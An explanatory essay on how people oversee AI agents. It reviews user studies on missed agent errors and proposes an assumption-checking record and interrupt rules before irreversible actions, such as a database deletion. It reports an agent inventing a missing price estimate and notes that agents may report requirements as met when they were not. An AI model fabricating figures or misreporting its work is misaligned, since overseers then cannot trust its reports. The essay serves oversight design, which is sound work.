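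A better display might help people catch what reports leave out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate, and only three of the six users noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two of the twelve users noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

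The researchers then built a display that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick next to each requirement met. Every item linked to the relevant step in the record. Twelve new participants judged four finished answers with this display and four with the ordinary record of steps. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
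| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the published percentages and averages. The new display made people faster, but they caught no more errors and were surer of the answers they wrongly accepted. With twelve people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in error detection. The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a tick.

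In an earlier comparison by the same team, participants caught 65% of wrong answers when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, and 39% when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. Each display came with different tasks, though, which may explain some of the gap.

Other studies also suggest that people's confidence can exceed their accuracy. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with its advice 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 81.3% when they saw a brief version. A longer version made almost no further difference. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people who took part in an agent's planning and execution helped to fix its mistakes but were no better at judging when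 to trust the result. Plausible plans seem to have misled them.

At least one result points in the other direction. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's explanations made people more accurate at evaluating its plans but had little effect on their trust. The plans were for a formal planning problem, in which exact rules determine what each action requires and changes. An explanation is probably more useful when the reader can check each step against a rule.

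### Checks that miss the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined more closely why people miss errors. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In some tasks, the agent's code passed all the supplied checks but contained a defect. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions.

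Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but it was often the wrong kind, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero, while testing it with a cancelled charge would have been sensible but revealed nothing. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

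Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is worrying for a company whose agents usually succeed.

These findings suggest that an operator needs to know which facts nobody has checked and what evidence would count against the agent's account. Faster access to the record is useful but doesn't provide either of these. In a small test of *AgentGUI* (2026), a display for long agent runs, eight people found information about output files 74 seconds faster than with a standard dashboard. They were answering questions set in advance, whereas our engineer had no reason to ask about the address.

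It may also be easier to prevent bad actions than to catch them as they happen. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell that a decision was needed.

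### A record for the staging agent

Suppose the company's software had prepared the following record just before the first deletion. It is much shorter than the audit packets some researchers propose, because the engineer has to read it during the run. The fourth row could come from a reason that the agent is required to give in the tool call.

| Field | Entry | Source | Check | Interrupt the engineer if |
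|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Delete the test accounts from staging | The engineer's request, copied by the software | Matches the saved request | The next action falls outside the request |
| Task status | Search done; 1,240 accounts found; none deleted | Runtime log | The search result is on file | The agent reports a step as done and there is no receipt |
| Assumption about the environment | "This connection leads to the staging copy" | Agent, asked before the call | Contradicted: the company's inventory lists the address as production's | The check contradicts the assumption, or there is no way to check it, and the next action is hard to undo |
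| Reason for the next action | "No payments on record, so these are test accounts" | Agent, asked before the call | In doubt: no payments, but some accounts logged in this morning | A known fact counts against the reason and the action is hard to undo |
| Uncertainty | "95% sure that this is staging; I have not looked up the address" | Agent, asked before the call | No check for a single case; compare past estimates with what turned out to be true | The agent is unsure and the action is hard to undo |

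The interruption rules follow a common recommendation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises asking for confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. A high figure in the last row should never cancel an interruption that another row has triggered, since the staging agent was 95% sure and wrong.

The third row would have prevented the harm, because it shows the agent's assumption beside a fact that contradicts it. The goal and the task status were both correct, and the engineer would have approved them. The fourth row might have made her hesitate, but test data can include realistic logins, so if she already believed she was looking at staging, she might have dismissed them. The software can put the contradiction from the third row in the first line of its message: "You asked for staging. This connection leads to production."

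The display helped because the software checked the agent's sentence against an inventory separate from the faulty settings file. If it had shown the sentence without checking it, the engineer would have read "staging" again and probably felt reassured.

A company that already knew to compare addresses could do so without asking the agent, but the question is still useful for two reasons. The answer gives later investigators a dated record of what the agent assumed, and whoever adds a fixed field about the environment has to specify a check for it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, reports that much oversight happens at this stage, when developers anticipate mistakes and configure agents to avoid them before giving them any work.

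### The cost of asking at every step

The staging run took six model calls and 36 seconds. If the software had produced a record at each call and the engineer had spent 20 seconds on each record, she would have needed two minutes to supervise the run.

Longer runs make this worse. Suppose an agent makes 300 model calls and writes 150 tokens for the record each time:

- The agent writes 300 × 150 = 45,000 extra tokens.
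- If the records stay in the context and the software resends the whole history with each call, as Codex does, the model has to take in 150 × (299 + 298 + … + 1), or about 6.7 million, extra tokens of input. Reusing stored computation makes these cheaper but not free.
- At 20 seconds per record, a person needs 100 minutes to read them all.

The software could keep the records out of the context, which would avoid most of the second drawback. The third would remain, and it gradually reduces the attention that the records depend on. An engineer who has approved 200 correct records is unlikely to read the next one closely. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

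Asking only before actions that are hard to undo takes far less work. In the staging run, the software would have asked the agent once, before the first deletion, and looked up one address. It could have repeated the lookup before each later batch without involving anyone. If the connection had really led to staging, the address would have matched. The engineer might still have had to glance at the accounts with recent logins, unless the company had configured the software to expect them in its test data.

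This approach relies on the surrounding software to recognise deletions, and it could miss those made by a script. The company would need to put the check at the database itself, so that every deletion has to pass it, whichever program sends the command.
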